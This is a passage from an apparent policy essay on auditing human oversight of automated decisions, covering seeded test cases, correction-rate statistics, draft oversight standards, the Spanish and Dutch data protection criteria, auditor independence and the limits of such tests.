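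A smaller test would give a much less precise estimate. If the auditor had seeded 25 cases and the reviewers had corrected three, the rate would again be 12%, but the interval would run from about 4% to 30%. For the same reason, the auditor cannot use the results to rank individual reviewers. If ten reviewers each receive ten seeded cases, a reviewer who normally catches 12% of errors has a 28% chance of missing all ten.

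### Checklists and unfinished standards

The same benefits office could pass a checklist audit. Its officers have attended a course on automation bias, their screen has an override button, and the manual requires them to read every file. Langer and colleagues point out that an auditor could keep adding more specific items indefinitely, such as particular skills or a maximum shift length. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could afterwards defend its own as the best possible. Small businesses, which lack a compliance department, may instead be so unsure of what the law requires that they avoid AI altogether.

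An organisation can also use testing to compare designs. The benefits office could leave half of its reviewers with the old screen and give the others one that hides the recommendation until they have entered a provisional decision. If the first group corrected 12 of 100 seeded cases and the second corrected 30, the office would have a good reason to adopt the new screen even though it is slower.

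Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment only when the checklist gives no clear answer. That approach would miss this office, which would clearly pass the checklist. An organisation that decides thousands of cases should run an experiment even after passing the checklist, because a bypass by definition satisfies the formal requirements. The checklist is still worth doing first, because it can reveal problems such as a missing override button without an experiment.

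Standards bodies have not yet agreed on how to test oversight. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the draft of international standard 42105, came out in November 2025 and was open for comments until 16 February 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, published the European draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The public enquiry in Germany ran until 7 October.

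The European draft has a separate part on human oversight. In December 2025, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency, still listed the topic under a draft that also covered logging and transparency. AESIA offers the guideline as practical advice until the European standards are approved.

According to its table of contents, the new part has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Other clauses cover overload, the time available to react, and review after the event. Mechanisms to keep reviewers independent appear only in the chapter on remote biometric identification.

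The clause on testing could matter a great deal, because Article 14 of the AI Act mentions only awareness. Under the act, a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. But a provider tests its product before a customer uses it. If twenty volunteers catch most errors in a quiet room, that is little evidence that officers with 400 files a day each would do the same. The deployer, which alone can change that number, would need to run its own test under its normal workload.

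### The Spanish criteria

Until the standards are final, an auditor can use the AEPD's criteria for judging how much a person takes part in a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The criteria appear in a blog post and are not binding, but they are more concrete than most official guidance. The AEPD recommends examining four aspects.

It defines competence as the authority to change the outcome. In its example, a prisoner applies for parole, and his file contains an algorithm's prediction that he will reoffend. A judge decides on the application. A prison officer handles the file but cannot change the prediction or the judge's decision, so the officer's involvement does not count as human intervention.

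Preparation and training concern the reviewer's ability to assess the decision, the factors behind it and the system's limits. For example, a health professional in the relevant specialty should review an automated diagnosis.

Independence and diligence concern pressure on the reviewer from inside or outside the organisation. An organisation that has spent heavily on a system may discourage people from questioning it. It may also limit how many decisions a reviewer can challenge, or leave her worse off for challenging them. The AEPD notes that her supervisors may defer to the system as much as she does. It therefore wants organisations to review the process continuously, in some cases with more than one person supervising decisions.

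The last aspect is whether the reviewer has the means to do the job. The procedure and the software must let her step in before the decision takes effect, which is impossible if, for instance, a system refuses a passenger just before the flight leaves. She needs the relevant information, including facts the system ignored, and tools that can read the system's data format. She also needs enough time for each decision.

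The Dutch data protection authority published a similar four-part framework in July 2025. It applies to all sectors and requires reviewers to consider every relevant factor, including those outside the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

The AEPD's criteria describe what a reviewer needs but set no thresholds, so an organisation could claim to meet each one just by producing a document. Measurements make this harder. To check competence, the auditor can try to enter an override. Seeded cases of different kinds show what the reviewers' training has prepared them to notice. If the override rate falls from 4% to 1% in the month after managers introduce a new target, while the software and the caseload stay the same, the reviewers are probably not independent. The time ratio shows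 whether reviewers have enough time, which is one of the most expensive means.

### Who audits, and with what access

An internal audit team has the best access, because it can read every log, insert test cases and interview reviewers at short notice. But it works for the organisation that would have to pay for more reviewers if the results were bad, so it should at least report to someone who is not responsible for the reviewers' output.

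Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that many employers using automated recruitment either did not complete a data protection impact assessment in time or completed one without adequate measures against the risks. Under the Working Party's guidelines on Article 22, this assessment should record how far people are involved in a decision and at what stage. Without that record, an auditor has to reconstruct the process.

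Outside auditors are more independent, and the EDPS wants them to examine human oversight regularly, including how far reviewers depend on the system, whether they see its output before forming a view, and whether the organisation's culture encourages them to challenge it. But an outside auditor sees only what the client provides, and a client can choose an auditor who asks for little. Term limits or rotation, which Laux proposes, would help keep auditors from growing too close to the organisations they examine. The scope of the audit also matters, because an employer can pass the bias audit under New York's Local Law 144 even if no recruiter ever changes a result.

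Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can carry out audits, order organisations to provide information, and compel access to the personal data they need for an investigation. They lack the staff to do this everywhere, so they have to choose which organisations to investigate.

European data protection authorities will jointly examine automated decision-making in recruitment in 2027. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chose this topic for its sixth coordinated enforcement action on 11 November 2026. The authorities will look at tools that screen candidates, focusing on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. Each national authority decides whether to take part, so employers in some countries may not be examined.

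The EDPB has not said how the authorities will test whether recruiters are really involved. If they only send employers a questionnaire, they are likely to get answers like those of British organisations, most of which reported significant checking. They would learn more by asking each employer for a list of rejected applicants, with the time of each rejection and the name of anyone who opened the application. Within days, this would show how many of the rejected applications anyone had opened. They could then test a few large employers by planting applications from qualified candidates whom the software has scored low.

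Cooperation between authorities would be especially useful where employers in several countries use the same supplier. If six authorities each seeded 50 cases and recruiters corrected 36 of the 300, the interval around 12% would narrow to about 9% to 16%. The pooled figure would measure how often recruiters in general correct errors when using that supplier's tool, but each authority would still need its own evidence against a particular employer.

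### Weaknesses of these tests and possible remedies

Reviewers may recognise a test case if the claimant is invented and the file is tidy and has no correspondence, and they will warn each other. Files based on real closed cases are harder to spot, particularly if they arrive at irregular intervals and have the usual scanned letters and gaps. After the test, the auditor can ask reviewers which cases they suspected and recalculate the correction rate without those cases. Telling staff that tests occur, without saying when, is fairer to them and may make them more careful with every file. If it does, the results will overstate the quality of the office's reviews only if it later stops testing.

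Reviewers should also be able to do more than read the file during an audit. The best ones may phone a claimant whose file looks wrong, but in a seeded case the claimant is invented and nobody would answer, so the test could penalise the most useful kind of review. To prevent this, the auditor can supply a working phone number answered by a colleague who knows the claimant's story, or count an attempt to call as a partial success and report it separately.

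Seeded cases can harm people. If a test used a living claimant's file and the block on its outcome failed, she could lose her benefit because of a planted error. Auditors should therefore use invented people or anonymised closed files, and check the block before the first test. They should also remove the cases from official statistics and from any data used to retrain the software. Seeded cases also take up review time while real claimants wait. At 12 minutes each, 100 cases would take 20 hours of careful review, so the office should add those hours to its staffing. That is far less than the 980 hours needed to reread three months of approvals.

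Staff may see the tests as entrapment, especially if a single missed case can appear in an appraisal. Ten cases are too few to distinguish a weak reviewer from an unlucky one, which is another reason to keep the results out of appraisals. An employer could agree with staff representatives to publish results only for whole teams, and to respond to a low correction rate by first examining the caseload.

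Managers can game any of the four measures. A manager whose bonus depends on the correction rate can tell reviewers to reject more, and one who must reach a time ratio of 1 can have them keep files open longer. The auditor can make this harder by reporting the measures together, because indiscriminate rejection raises the correction rate but also causes errors on the control cases, and idle time raises the time ratio without improving corrections. The auditor should also change the kinds of planted error from one audit to the next, to check whether reviewers have only learned to catch the earlier kinds.

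Vendors may refuse access to their software on grounds of trade secrecy. Seeded cases partly avoid this problem because the auditor needs to know only what the reviewer saw and did, not the formula behind the score. The auditor must still be able to insert cases and export logs, and a vendor that runs the whole system online can prevent both. A deployer should therefore secure these rights in the contract before buying the software. If the vendor still refuses, a regulator can examine the material in confidence. The CJEU takes a similar approach by having courts and authorities weigh trade secrets against a person's right to an explanation.

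Some decisions have no agreed right answer, which is the hardest limit on these audits. Langer and colleagues note that a system cannot satisfy all of the several definitions of fairness at once. An auditor cannot plant a "known wrong" recommendation in a case where reasonable officers would disagree, such as whether an illness excuses a missed appointment. She can still plant errors that are wrong on any view, such as a recommendation that fails to account for a hospital letter in the file. For disputed cases, she can send the same file to several officers, with a recommendation to cancel the benefit in one version and to continue it in the other. If 80% cancel in the first version and 30% in the second, the recommendation is determining the outcome in many of these cases, even though nobody can say which answers were mistaken.
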